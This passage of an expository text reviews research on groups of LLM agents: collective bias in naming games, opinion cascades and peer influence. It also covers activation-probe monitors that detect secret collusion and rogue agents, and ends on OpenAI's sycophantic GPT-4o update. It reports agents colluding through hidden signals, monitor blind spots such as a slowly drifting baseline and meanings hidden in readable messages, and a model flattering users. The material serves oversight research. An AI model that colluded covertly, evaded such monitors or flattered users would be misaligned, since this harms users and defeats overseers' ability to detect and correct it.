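Llama 3.1's choices after each short history show where the bias comes from. An agent's first choice was M with probability 0.508. In the second round, it kept its letter 99.4 percent of the time after a match and switched to its partner's letter 97.3 percent of the time after a mismatch. Averaged over the four possible first rounds, the probability that its second choice was M was 0.487. Neither probability of M differed significantly from one half.

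The third choice is where the symmetry breaks. Because agents nearly always follow the rule in the second round, only eight of the sixteen possible two-round histories are common. They form four mirror-image pairs, in which swapping M and Q throughout turns one history into the other. A model that treated the letters alike would give mirror-image responses to mirror-image histories. Llama 3.1 does not:

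| The agent's first two rounds | Probability of M next | Probability of Q next in the mirror image |
|---|---|---|
| Played M against Q, then Q against M | 0.848 | 0.451 |
| Played Q against M, then matched on M | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| Matched on Q, then played Q against M | 0.936 | 0.841 |
| Matched on M twice | 0.999 | 0.989 |

All four rows lean towards M. Averaged over the eight histories, the probability of M is 0.563, and the first row accounts for nearly four fifths of the excess over one half. An agent in that row has failed twice. It switched from its first letter to its partner's, then met a new partner who played the letter it had just given up. The agent returned to its first letter 85 percent of the time when that letter was M, but only 45 percent of the time when it was Q.

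The game amplifies even a modest lean in the third round. The more often agents play M, the more often their partners match on M, and agents rarely switch from a letter that has just produced a match. The table probably understates the effect, since some partners will have played more rounds and so will already lean further towards M. Llama 3.1 showed this kind of bias even before Meta trained it to follow instructions. Flint Ashery and colleagues repeated the measurement on that earlier version, using two random strings between which it had no initial preference, and found a strong lean by the second choice.

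The network was thus biased from the start, in that it tended to respond unequally to histories that agents acquire only by playing. As in the example of the two booking sites, first choices could not have revealed this bias. But anyone can find it without live partners by writing such a history into a prompt and putting the question to a single copy of the model. The table does not explain why two failures affect the letters so differently, and finding out would require looking inside the network.

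In the same experiments, Flint Ashery and colleagues measured how firmly a group holds to a convention. They started with groups in which every agent remembered only one letter, then added agents that always played the other. The share of these committed agents needed to convert the rest ranged from 2 percent (one agent in a group of 48) to 67 percent, depending on the model and the letter. In comparable experiments with people, it was about 25 percent. When groups running on Llama 3.1 began in full agreement on the letter they tended not to choose, they abandoned it without any committed agents.

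### Whether the models had read about the game

Language models train on much of the scientific literature, including papers about coordination games. In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) argue that the agents may therefore have reproduced a result they had learned in training. *Data leakage* is the usual term for testing a model on material that was in its training data.

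Barrie and Törnberg gave the description of the game to 14 models, ten times each. They asked whether it resembled any known theory, what the best move was after a match, and how the game would end. Most models identified it as a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice. Many, but fewer, correctly predicted how the game would end. Barrie and Törnberg conclude that an observer cannot distinguish conventions that form through interaction from those that models reproduce from their training data. They think disguising the letters would not help, because the game's structure would still be recognisable. A completely new game would avoid the problem, but researchers would first need a sound theory of how people behave in it.

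They also found that the experiment's code uses a rule from the standard naming game, in which a player who achieves a match discards every other name from its list. This rule by itself makes later matches on the same name more likely, so they regard the agents' repetition of that name as trivial.

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answer that the discarding rule can only make pairs consistent. If twelve pairs each match on a different name and stick to it, the group never agrees on one. Later simulations by the same researchers address this more directly. An agent with a full memory drops only its oldest round, and groups still reach agreement.

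In response to the concern about data leakage, Flint Ashery and colleagues report that they asked several models, five times each, whether they faced one player or a whole population, and every answer was one player. A model that assumes a single partner has no reason to expect a convention to spread through a group, and the strategy it calls optimal, keeping the first name that works, could even prevent one. The researchers also argue that recall does not explain some of the behaviour. Recalling that coordination games end in agreement would not determine which of two equivalent letters an agent prefers, and the preferred letter varies between models. Players who simply followed the known best strategy also would not give up an established convention because a minority ignored it.

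Both sides rely partly on asking models about the game, which is weak evidence because a model's answers may not reflect what influences its choices during play. The behavioural evidence is better. On collective bias it favours the reply, since nothing in the literature on coordination games would lead one to expect 0.848 after one history and 0.451 after its mirror image. The objection is stronger against the idea that these agents organise themselves as people do.

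Where the responses came from matters less for the relation between a group and its members. Even if Llama 3.1 learned from game-theory papers to repeat a successful choice, it still repeats it, and its responses lead to the group's convention in the same way. The source would matter for predicting other cases, because agents whose task resembles no published experiment might respond quite differently.

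### The same agents in larger groups

The first experiments compared one agent with groups of mostly one size. Flint and colleagues, a team that includes the same three researchers, varied group size from two agents to many thousands. Querying a language model at every step would have been too expensive, so they measured the model's response probabilities once for every possible memory and had simulated agents look them up. Where they also ran groups of live models, the results closely matched the simulations.

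They did this for GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B, a model in the Qwen family. Instead of letters, the agents chose between words in eleven pairs from a benchmark of social stereotypes, such as "man" and "woman". In groups of 24, the relation between the first choices of single agents and the convention of the group took three forms, each of which occurred with both Llama and GPT:

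- *Amplification.* Single agents leaned towards "Mexican" over "American", and groups chose it more often still.
- *Creation.* Single agents had no preference between "White" and "African", but groups favoured "African".
- *Reversal.* Single agents leaned towards "straight" over "gay", but groups favoured "gay".

First choices are a poor guide even to which word a group will settle on. For "her" and "his", all four models started with nearly identical tendencies, yet groups running on Qwen and Phi settled on "her" and groups running on GPT and Llama settled on "his". Knowing the first choices and assuming that interaction strengthens them is not enough to predict the result either. Flint and colleagues compared their results with a mathematical version of the game in which each agent's bias stays fixed regardless of its history. Phi came closest to the predictions but still departed strongly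 from them in five of the eleven word pairs.

Larger groups made the outcome more certain. For GPT with "White" and "African", the share of runs that ended on "African" was 0.626, 0.720, 0.981 and 1.00 at four increasing group sizes. Early luck can decide the outcome in a small group but averages out in a large one.

The group size beyond which the same word wins every time is two agents for Llama with "short" and "tall", but about 10,000 for Qwen with "Black" and "White". An outcome that occurs only some of the time when a developer tests two dozen agents may therefore become certain when the developer deploys thousands.

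Group size can also change the kind of outcome. Llama's reversal from "straight" to "gay" appears only in groups of six or more. With "old" and "young", or "less" and "more", small groups running on Llama reach agreement, but beyond a certain size, a growing share of groups stay mixed. These results violate Wimsatt's size-scaling condition more seriously than a tied vote does, because adding identical members reverses a preference or prevents a decision.

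### The same agents with different partners

In all these groups, any agent could meet any other. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) used the same recorded responses and changed only which agents could meet. Every agent had four fixed partners in one arrangement, while in another most had a few and some had dozens. The groups ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 agents.

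The arrangement usually did not affect which word won. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the same word usually won in every arrangement. The two exceptions, both with GPT, matter because the agents' response function was identical throughout. When any agent could meet any other, "she" beat "he" in 95 percent of groups of 1,000 and in all larger groups. When each agent had four fixed partners, "he" won in 71 percent of groups of 1,000, 95 percent of groups of 10,000 and all groups of 100,000. Chance cannot explain this reversal, because it became more reliable as the groups grew.

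The arrangement had stronger effects on whether a group agreed and how fast. Some groups took twelve times as long to agree when each agent had only four partners. But large Llama groups, which had failed to agree on two word pairs, did agree on one of them when agents had few partners. This depended on agents keeping the same partners, so that neighbouring agents' memories became similar.

Passaro and colleagues also placed committed agents in groups that had already settled on a convention. In the most uneven network, the typical share of committed agents needed to overturn the convention was 3 percent if they had the most partners, 16 percent if they were placed at random, and 35 percent if they had the fewest partners. Someone assessing how hard a group is to manipulate therefore needs to know how its agents are connected, as well as test the model. For most of the models, conventions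 were also harder to overturn in groups where any agent could meet any other than in networked groups, so tests on fully mixed groups can make a networked system look safer than it is.

These findings support the arrangement claim about as cleanly as an experiment can. They don't support the underivability claim, because Passaro and colleagues obtained every result by combining recorded responses with a list of who meets whom.

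### Posts that spread through a network

An agent in the naming game never learns how many partners it has. An agent on a social network might learn this, and its position could then affect how it responds as well as what opportunities it gets. Baumann and Starnini tested this with simulated networks of 1,000 agents running on Mistral 7B, a small open model with seven billion parameters. Each agent decided whether to share a political post. The prompt told it to act as a user who tries to maximise engagement, showed it the post, stated how many of the accounts it followed supported it, and asked for "YES" or "NO". Agents had no memory, but the scaffold asked an agent again whenever another of its contacts shared the post.

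Baumann and Starnini first measured the response function of a single agent. They asked the model 200 times for each combination of post, number of contacts and number of sharing contacts, or about two million queries per post. The fraction of contacts who had shared a post did not by itself determine whether the agent shared it. With that fraction at 20 percent, the agent shared a post with probability at most 0.01 when it had 10 contacts, and between 0.20 and 0.94, depending on the post, when it had 100.

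A post's content mattered most for agents with few contacts. If one of an agent's three contacts had shared a post that defended gun ownership, the agent shared it with probability 0.82. For the other three posts, two about migration and one about defunding the police, the probability was at most 0.23.

To get from these single decisions to a *cascade*, in which sharing spreads from agent to agent, one has to allow for repeated requests. Let *f*(*m*, *k*) be the probability that an agent with *k* contacts shares the post when asked at the moment *m* of them have shared it. The probability that it has shared by the time *m* contacts have done so is one minus the probability that it declined every time:

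*F*(*m*, *k*) = 1 − (1 − *f*(1, *k*)) × (1 − *f*(2, *k*)) × … × (1 − *f*(*m*, *k*)).

With invented values of 0.1 for the first request and 0.3 for the second, the result is 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.37. Baumann and Starnini put *F* into a mean-field theory of cascades and compared its predictions with networks of live models in which different shares of agents had already posted at the start. The theory predicted the final size of the cascades well, as well as the starting share at which a post suddenly reached most of the network. The police post, and to a lesser extent one of the migration posts, spread slightly earlier than predicted.

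They then repeated the calculation with less informative measurements. One version averaged the responses over all numbers of contacts in a network, giving a single curve that depended only on the percentage of an agent's contacts who had shared the post. For a network with a few very well-connected agents, this curve predicted that a post would take off even if a vanishingly small fraction of agents shared it at the start. In the networks of live models, between 6 and 15 percent of agents had to share it at the start. Only 11 percent of agents in that network had ten or more contacts, but their responses made up 94 percent of the average, and agents with that many contacts share more readily at a given percentage.

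Baumann and Starnini also weighted the responses by how many agents had each number of contacts, but the error remained. The sign of the error also varies. On a sparse network, the gun post reached about 73 percent of agents from a start of less than 2 percent, and using the averaged response failed to predict this cascade at all. Assigning every agent the response of one with 155 contacts, which imitates a test in a single large group, also failed. Posts spread from the smallest start when the experimenters applied this response by share, but hardly spread at all when they applied it by number.

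### What it means to study an agent alone

Flint Ashery and colleagues write that collective bias is "not easily deducible from analyzing isolated agents". Baumann and Starnini hold that measurements of a single agent can predict collective behaviour if they capture the situation in which the agent acts. "Isolated" and "single" mean different things here, so the two claims do not necessarily conflict.

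Measurements of a single agent fail when the agent has no history and sees no one else's choices. They miss the preference for M, give the wrong direction for "straight" and "gay", and cannot distinguish the models that settle on "her" from those that settle on "his". But researchers can also query one copy of a model without live partners and describe the partners' choices in the prompt. Flint and colleagues and Baumann and Starnini obtained their response functions this way, and both groups of researchers used them to reproduce the behaviour of whole groups of models. On this evidence, single-agent tests failed mostly because researchers had asked about the wrong situations.

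However, whether GPT groups chose "she" or "he" depended on who met whom as well as on the response function. A defender of explaining the network can therefore count the measurements in context as part of that explanation, but not the facts about the scaffold that are also needed to predict the group's choice.

The success of the cascade predictions is also unsurprising, as Baumann and Starnini themselves say. Their agents respond only to the post and two numbers, and the researchers measured the response to every combination that occurred in their networks. The experiment establishes that leaving out one of the numbers causes large errors, and that the theory can replace a thousand live agents once the measurement is complete.

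Complete measurement soon becomes impossible. The 1,365 possible memories in the two-word game are manageable, but with ten letters, as in the original experiment, the number is

1 + 100 + 100² + 100³ + 100⁴ + 100⁵ ≈ 10 billion.

Most of these memories never occur, and the easiest way to find out which ones do is to run the group. But researchers would then be using the group to decide how to study the individual model, which weakens the claim that individual study came first. Choosing what to vary raises a similar problem, because nobody could know in advance that the number of contacts would matter so much even when the percentage is fixed.

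Theory can reduce the work. Baumann and Starnini derive from their equations how much an error in each measured response would change the size of a cascade. The responses of well-connected agents matter out of proportion to the number of such agents, and errors matter most near the point where a post takes off. A researcher with a limited budget could start with these measurements. But a simple correction for a network's shape would not work, because two posts can depend equally strongly on the number of contacts and still produce errors that differ by a factor of two on the same network.

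Baumann and Starnini suggest a way to make the dispute testable for more complex agents. The experimenter starts with a single response function, then measures a separate one for each *persona* (the character that a prompt assigns to an agent), then lets the response depend on the agent's history, comparing the predicted group with the real one after each step. The step at which the prediction matches shows how much detail about the agents is needed to predict the group's behaviour. If it matches at an early step, studying the model in context is enough for practical purposes. If it matches only when the description includes nearly everything the agents have read, the prediction has become a simulation of the group in Bedau's sense.

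Someone with a perfect response function could predict that a group will settle on M without knowing why Llama 3.1 returns to M more readily than to Q.

### From identical copies to mixed groups

Real agents differ from the models in these experiments in ways that make measurement harder. The cascade study used one small model, one prompt wording and four posts, and Baumann and Starnini did not test whether rewording the gun post would change its unusual spread. The naming-game experiments used larger models, though these are now well behind the best available. Those models had to answer before giving reasons, so that written reasoning could not influence the choice. Agents in current use often reason at length before they act, and such reasoning can reduce steady cooperation to almost none, as it did in the trust game. Current agents also exchange free text, use tools and change files. A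 list of words or a count of contacts captures very little of that, so the finding that context matters probably applies to real agents better than any of the measured numbers.

Identical agents are also a special case because copies of one model share the same quirks, which reinforce each other. In a group that is half Phi and half GPT, a tendency towards "her" might cancel a tendency towards "his", or one might prevail. Baumann and Starnini expect that predicting such a group would require a separate response function for each model. This assumes that agents respond to what others choose and not to how they argue for it.

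*Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) tested how seven open models, with 4 to 72 billion parameters, influence each other when they disagree. Two models first labelled the same text independently, for instance as sarcastic or literal, and each explained its answer. When they disagreed, one of them, the listener, saw both answers and explanations and chose again. The researchers repeated each round ten times to measure how much the listener's probability of giving the other model's answer increased. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means the listener always switches.

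Most scores were above 0.5, so a single message often overturned a decision. Across models and tasks, models that were more consistent when working alone were on average easier to sway. For example, Google's Gemma 27B scored 0.89 as a listener in the sarcasm task, even though its label for nearly every text had stayed the same across ten attempts alone. When two models from the same family disagreed, the smaller one was often about as persuasive as the larger, so larger models had no general advantage.

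Small changes to the prompt could matter as much as the choice of model. In the sarcasm task, Qwen 72B scored 0.13 when Llama 70B disagreed with it, but 0.76 when the prompt left out Qwen's own earlier answer and explanation. Llama scored 0.53 with or without its own earlier answer and explanation. How easily a model is influenced therefore depends partly on how much of its earlier output the scaffold includes in the prompt, and the size of this effect varies between models.

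The effect of mixing models on the stability of pairs varied. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was less easily swayed by other models than by a copy of itself, while Llama 70B was more easily swayed. These comparisons need some caution because the mixed and unmixed pairs were not always judging the same texts. Two copies of one model can disagree only about texts that it labels inconsistently, whereas two different models can also disagree about texts that each always labels the same way.

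Laustsen and colleagues conclude that developers must evaluate models in the combinations in which they will run. Their own data suggest that a simpler approach may be possible. Scores varied about twice as much between listeners as between speakers, so testing each model on a varied set of opposing messages might predict much of what happens in a pair. The data don't show whether this would also work for a larger mixed group, because the experiment ended after one reply. In a continuing exchange, the listener's new answer would become the next message, and an agent that had just changed its answer might argue for it quite differently from one that had held that position from the start.

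## Measuring the internals of several agents at once

To explain why agents in a group respond as they do, researchers have to examine the internals of several agents and relate the findings to each other.

The idea is older than today's language-model agents. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several networks learn by trial and error to act in a shared environment, usually a game. In a 2023 thesis, Niko Grupen studied networks that had to estimate concepts chosen by people, such as a teammate's position, before they acted. By changing one of these estimates and watching what the agents did, he could tell whether they had learned to coordinate and whether one was leaving the work to others. This method requires networks designed around such concepts, and existing language models were not designed that way. In 2025, Yoann Poupart and colleagues argued for "direct interpretability", which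 uses tools such as sparse autoencoders and interventions on activations to examine ordinary networks after training, so it suits existing language models.

### Combining four scores into one judgement

In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) tested whether activations reveal secret coordination within a group of agents. In their main set of 50 scenarios, a committee of four agents discusses two options and votes. Each scenario has an honest version and a collusive one, in which two of the four secretly push for the worse option. All the agents in a group run on the same model. The experiment covered the open models Qwen3-32B, Llama-3.1-70B, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and GPT-OSS-20B.

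Rose and colleagues first use a probe to score each agent. They train the probe to separate colluding agents from honest ones, using activations from layers near the middle of the network at the end of an agent's public messages. The probe's weights define a direction *d* in activation space, and an agent with activations *z* gets the score *s* = *z* · *d*. The score is higher the more the agent's activations resemble those of the colluding agents.

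One agent's score says little about the group, so Rose and colleagues tried five ways of combining information from all four:

- *Peak Suspicion* takes the highest score.
- *Deception Split* takes the average of the two highest scores minus the average of the two lowest.
- *Asymmetry Probe* feeds the variance, range and average of the scores, together with the Deception Split, into a second classifier.
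- *Sorted Concatenation* orders the agents by score, joins their full activations into one long list, compresses it and trains a classifier on the result.
- *Activation Alignment* ignores the scores and measures how similar the agents' activations are, averaged over all pairs.

Suppose four agents score 1.9, 1.5, 0.2 and −0.1. Peak Suspicion is 1.9 and Deception Split is 1.7 − 0.05 = 1.65. If all four scored 1.7, Peak Suspicion would still be high, but Deception Split would be zero.

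Deception Split comes from a statistical test. The test assumes that honest agents' scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ around a common average, and that two colluding agents have a higher average. For the pair that fits best, the observed scores are exp(*S*²/2σ²) times as likely if that pair colluded as if nobody did, where *S* is the Deception Split. With *S* = 1.65 and σ = 0.5, the ratio is about 230. This overstates the evidence because it is the ratio for the most suspicious of six possible pairs, so one has to set the alarm threshold using honest groups. The formula also treats the four scores as independent, which is doubtful for agents that have read the same discussion. Peak Suspicion is the better test if only one agent stands out. Rose and colleagues know of no test that is best in every case.

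### Accuracy within and across scenarios

Rose and colleagues measure accuracy by the probability that a randomly chosen collusive run looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest run. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The committee scenarios cover 17 domains, such as medicine and law, and each test used a domain left out of training. The four methods that use the probe reached 1.00 with every model, and Activation Alignment scored between 0.91 and 1.00.

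They then applied the same probes, without retraining, to two other sets of scenarios. In one, groups did different kinds of work, such as reviewing code or preparing a news story. In the other, agents played blackjack, and two of them shared information through hidden signals. Each cell below gives the accuracy on the varied tasks, then on blackjack.

| Method | Qwen | Llama | DeepSeek | GPT-OSS |
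|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak Suspicion | 0.84, 1.00 | 0.90, 1.00 | 0.84, 0.98 | 0.56, 0.74 |
| Deception Split | 0.88, 0.99 | 0.92, 0.99 | 0.69, 0.87 | 0.65, 0.40 |
| Asymmetry Probe | 0.87, 1.00 | 0.93, 1.00 | 0.86, 0.99 | 0.64, 0.65 |
| Sorted Concatenation | 0.82, 1.00 | 0.89, 1.00 | 0.75, 1.00 | 0.62, 0.77 |
| Activation Alignment | 0.48, 1.00 | 0.73, 1.00 | 0.58, 0.76 | 0.72, 0.99 |

For every model, at least one method separates the blackjack runs almost perfectly. Claude Sonnet caught only 11 of the 20 collusive games by reading transcripts, even after seeing examples of the probes' training data. But the best method varies by model. Activation Alignment scores 0.99 with GPT-OSS and 0.76 with DeepSeek, whereas Sorted Concatenation scores 0.77 with GPT-OSS and 1.00 with DeepSeek. Someone picking a method in advance for a new model could therefore do much worse than the best figure in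 each column.

The averages also include failures on particular tasks. When GPT-OSS agents prepared research reports, Peak Suspicion scored 0.12, so it usually ranked honest groups as more suspicious than collusive ones. GPT-OSS is the smallest of the four models, and Rose and colleagues report that detection improves with size. But four models are too few to establish this trend, and GPT-OSS produced usable collusive runs in only three of the six kinds of varied task.

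Larger groups were harder to judge on the varied tasks. The best score was 0.88 in groups of four and about 0.64 to 0.74 in groups of eight Qwen agents, depending on how many agents colluded. Accuracy on blackjack stayed close to perfect.

A monitor also has to avoid false alarms. When Rose and colleagues allowed them in 1 percent of honest runs, the best method for Llama caught 38 percent of collusive runs on the varied tasks, though a 1 percent rate is hard to measure precisely with only 36 honest runs in that set. They suggest a monitor that multiplies suitably calibrated evidence from each round and raises an alarm once the product reaches 100, which would keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1 percent. They worked out the theory and left large-scale tests for later.

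### What the probe may have learned

The colluding agents had different system prompts from the honest ones, so the probe may have learned to detect the instruction to collude rather than the collusion. To guard against this, Rose and colleagues varied the names and wording across scenarios, made some honest agents argue forcefully, and gave all four agents the same user prompt at the final step. They also trained a *null probe* to separate two random halves of the honest agents. It performed near chance, which is evidence that their procedure does not simply find a difference between any two groups of agents.

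The null probe compares only agents that had not been told to collude, so it cannot show whether the main probe detects the instruction to collude. The system prompt stays in the network's input and can still affect the activations at the end of a message. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that they could not directly verify what the signal represents. A better test might use the 14 committee runs they discarded because the agents told to collude had not clearly done so. If the main probe gave these agents high scores too, it would be responding mainly to what they had been told.

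Their test on uninstructed behaviour gives some reason for concern. It used 480 rounds from another research team's environment, in which two agents review each other's work with too little information to check it properly. Rose and colleagues counted at least one agent's behaviour as collusive in 229 of those rounds. Sorted Concatenation scored 0.73 and Activation Alignment 0.64, but the other three methods scored between 0.49 and 0.51, no better than guessing.

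The three methods that failed reduce each agent to its probe score, while the two that did better also use the full activations. The activations therefore seem to contain some relevant information, but the direction learned from instructed collusion misses it. It is also unclear what the detectors should have found. The agents explicitly mentioned coordination in only 2 of the 229 rounds, and they may have shown poor judgement without meaning to collude.

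### Agents whose activations look alike

Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Go Rogue*, make a claim about how activations in different agents are related. When misleading information spreads through a group, they say, the affected agents' activations cluster together. If agents *i* and *j* are affected and agent *k* is not, then

distance(*h*_i, *h*_j) < distance(*h*_i, *h*_k),

where *h* is an agent's activations at the last layer and last token, and the distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between two sets of activations. They attribute the clustering to messages through which one agent influences another.

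Their detector, however, compares each agent's activations with an average from normal runs, rather than with other agents' activations, and flags any agent whose distance from this average exceeds 0.12. It achieved *F1 scores* of 0.92 to 0.95 across five sets of tasks with groups running on GPT-OSS-20B. (An F1 score ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if a detector finds most of the affected agents and most of the agents it flags are truly affected.) The strongest competing method, which analyses messages and who sends them to whom, scored 0.69 to 0.74 when agents worked in synchronised rounds and 0.41 to 0.46 when they did not. Xu and colleagues' detector was more than 97 percent accurate in tests with four models and groups of 8 to 80 agents.

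These results are good evidence that affected agents differ from normal ones, but they don't test the clustering claim. Suppose two agents' activations each point 40 degrees away from the normal average, on opposite sides. Each is at a distance of 0.23 from normal, so the detector flags both. But the distance between them is 0.83, so they are much less like each other than like a normal agent, and the clustering claim would be false even though the detector works perfectly.

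Even if affected agents cluster, messages between them may not be the reason. Two agents that received the same misleading document would probably have similar activations without communicating. Agents that share a model, a task and a discussion are likely to resemble one another anyway. To establish influence, researchers would need to change what one agent sends and measure the effect on the other.

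Rose and colleagues ran into the same difficulty when they defined collusion. Their ideal definition requires that an agent would not have taken the harmful action without certain messages. Checking this means rerunning the group with those messages removed, which is not always possible. They therefore used a weaker definition, which requires only that the agents communicated and then acted harmfully. A detector that meets this standard can identify suspicious groups without showing that the communication caused their behaviour.

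Xu and colleagues did intervene on activations, though for a different purpose. When their system flags an agent, it moves the agent's last-layer activations towards the normal average and generates the response again:

*h*_new = *h* + λ(μ − *h*).

Here μ is the normal average, and λ rises from 0 to 1 as the distance from normal grows from 0.12 to 0.35. The intervention reduced the rate of harmful outcomes from 85–91 percent to 2–5 percent. Groups still finished at least 96 percent of their tasks, though a task could count as finished without being correct.

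Changing these activations changes what an agent does. But the last layer feeds directly into the choice of the next token, so almost any large change there would alter the output. The intervention also moves every part of the activations towards normal at once. It is useful as a repair, but it does not identify which part of the network responded to the misleading information or which message carried it.

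### Tracing what one agent takes from another

In their research agenda *Towards Ethical Multi-Agent Systems of Large Language Models*, Lee, Lauscher and Albrecht (2025) call mechanistic interpretability "uniquely suited" to multi-agent failures because these arise from information that flows between agents. Their targets include toxic agreement, in which agents repeat and reinforce one another's harmful statements, and groupthink, in which pressure to conform produces a consensus that the evidence does not support.

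They propose looking for the *attention heads* involved, the components that move information from earlier tokens to later ones. If a head in one agent's network copies harmful words from another agent's message, disabling it should weaken toxic agreement. Researchers would record each finding on a "mechanism card", with the components involved, the causal evidence for them, a diagram of how information passes between the agents, testable predictions, and the results of attempted repairs. They could then make a successful repair permanent by training a small adapter for the components responsible.

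The two detection studies carry out parts of this plan. Rose and colleagues combine measurements of individual agents with a judgement about the group, and Xu and colleagues repair behaviour by changing activations. Neither detection method identifies an attention head or follows a message from one network into another. Lee and colleagues illustrate that step with an invented conversation in which two agents decide to exclude a group of people from a forum, and changing one attention head prevents it.

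Their argument that mechanistic tools are "uniquely suited" is weaker than the case for trying them. Language-model agents normally exchange only text, so an attention head in agent B that copies from agent A's message is copying from B's own input. Mechanistic tools can explain what B does with the message, but a conversation log is enough to show that A sent it. Other methods can also track information flow. In the naming game, recorded response functions predicted which convention a group would reach without anyone examining a network's internals.

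Mechanistic tools could explain those responses, such as why Llama 3.1, after two failed rounds, returned to its first letter more often when that letter was M than when it was Q. A researcher could copy activations from the run with one history into the run with the other, one component at a time, to find which component's activations remove the difference. The researcher could then alter that component, measure the response function again, and use the result to predict how the whole group would behave. If the group's bias disappeared as predicted, a part of one network would help explain a convention among many agents, and the explanation would require only a model-level intervention and the rules of the game.

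### Access and mixed groups

All of these methods require access to the agents' activations. A company that runs its own agents on open models has this access. So does a provider that hosts a closed model, although its customers don't. If a travel company's agent negotiates with an airline's agent and each runs on a different provider's closed model, probably nobody can observe both networks. Xu and colleagues point out that some organisations use local open models for private tasks and send harder ones to a commercial service. The researchers' detector could monitor the local agents but not the commercial service.

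Mixed groups also raise a measurement problem. Two models' activations may differ in length, and even if the lengths match, the hundredth number in one need not correspond to the hundredth in the other. Activation Alignment therefore has no direct meaning for a group that is half Llama and half Qwen. Rose and colleagues trained a separate probe for each of their four models and tested groups in which every agent ran the same model.

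Xu and colleagues suggest keeping a separate normal average for each model. Researchers can then put each agent's distance from normal on a common scale by comparing it with the distances of normal agents on the same model. They can use this scale to judge which agent is most unusual, but not whether two agents on different models are in the same internal state. For that, they would have to learn how to translate between the two models' activations, or compare how similar interventions affect the models' behaviour.

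### Meanings without a human label

Probes can find only properties that people can name. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) consider the possibility that models also use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. They worry that these distinctions could spread through a group of agents while the agents' messages remain readable. Agent A's internal state would influence how it words a message, the message would influence agent B's internal state, and B's reply would pass the influence on. Repeated exchanges could amplify or alter these states, a process they call "model-native semantic drift".

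Part of their case is a counting argument. If a network can be in *N* internal states, those states can be divided into two classes in 2^*N* ways. Ten states already allow 1,024 divisions, and real networks allow far too many for people to describe. Pierucci and colleagues accept that most of these divisions are arbitrary and play no part in what the network does. The argument shows that networks could use distinctions people haven't named. Whether trained models do is a question for experiments, which the paper proposes.

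They also cite earlier studies which found that agents trained together can develop codes that work well for them but that people find hard to interpret. In one study, agents that began with human language drifted away from it when training rewarded only success at a task. This is fairly direct evidence that drift can happen during training. Most of the language-model agents discussed so far have fixed weights, so a word can gradually acquire a new effect only if something else in the input changes, such as the agent's memory or the earlier conversation. Drift in these agents should therefore leave a record in the text, though people may not recognise its importance.

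Xu and colleagues' detector could help because it needs only examples of normal behaviour, with no label for the unusual state. But it may fail if the change is gradual. When agents work in rounds, the detector updates its baseline after each round, taking 70 percent from the old average and 30 percent from agents it has just classified as normal. After ten rounds, the original average contributes less than 3 percent. If all the agents drifted slowly enough, the baseline could drift with them. Xu and colleagues say that attacks which shift activations gradually remain an open problem. Keeping the original average as a fixed reference would reveal such a shift, but would also cause more false alarms when the agents' work changes for ordinary reasons.

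### Following a cause through a message

To show that one agent's activations influence another's, an experimenter has to change the first agent's activations and trace the effect through the message it sends. Suppose a travel agent asks a budget agent to approve a flight, and researchers have found a direction in the travel agent's activations that seems to represent urgency. They rerun the exchange from just before the travel agent writes its request, many times under each of five conditions. The percentages are invented.

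| Condition | Budget agent objects |
|---|---|
| Nothing is changed | 70 percent |
| Urgency is increased in the travel agent, and the budget agent receives the new message | 30 percent |
| Urgency is increased in the travel agent, but the budget agent receives the original message | 70 percent |
| The travel agent is left alone, but the budget agent receives the new message | 30 percent |
| The budget agent receives the new message, but selected activations in its network are reset to their values for the original message | 65 percent |

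The drop from 70 to 30 percent shows that changing the travel agent's activations affects the budget agent's decision. The effect disappears when the budget agent receives the original message, so it does not reach the budget agent by another route, such as a shared file. The new message produces the full effect even when the travel agent's activations are unchanged. Resetting the selected activations in the budget agent removes 35 of the 40 percentage points, which suggests that most of the effect passes through them.

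The experiment needs controls for both agents. Changing the travel agent's activations by the same amount in a random direction should have much less effect, and so should resetting other activations in the budget agent. Pierucci and colleagues recommend similar controls for single networks, and advise choosing the direction and the outcome on one set of data before testing them on another. The two messages may also differ in length, so their tokens may not correspond one to one. The researchers could reset activations at the last token before the budget agent's decision, which exists in both cases.

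If the message is the only link between the agents, the experiment divides into two studies of single networks. One examines how the travel agent's activations shape the message, and the other examines how the message shapes the budget agent's activations. This supports the view that model-level tools, applied to the right inputs, explain most of what a group does. But the method becomes laborious in a long conversation, because each reply changes the next input and a small early effect may grow or disappear over many exchanges.

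The same set-up could test the concern about hidden meanings. The researchers would replace the new message with a paraphrase that human readers judge to have the same meaning. If the budget agent still objects only 30 percent of the time, the meaning people can read is probably enough to explain the effect. If objections return to 70 percent, the effect depended on something in the wording the readers missed. It could be a distinction people have no concept for, or just a phrase such as "last chance" that the paraphrase left out. The researchers would have to try more rewordings to find out which.

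## Observations and incident reports from deployed systems

When a released product starts to misbehave, its engineers have to work backwards from complaints and logs to find what changed, whereas researchers running an experiment decide in advance what to vary. AI companies have published several investigations of this kind, and outside researchers have studied a social network where AI agents post. They report causes in training, serving software, instructions and the exchanges between agents.

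### An update that made ChatGPT flatter its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning overly agreeable. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version the next day.

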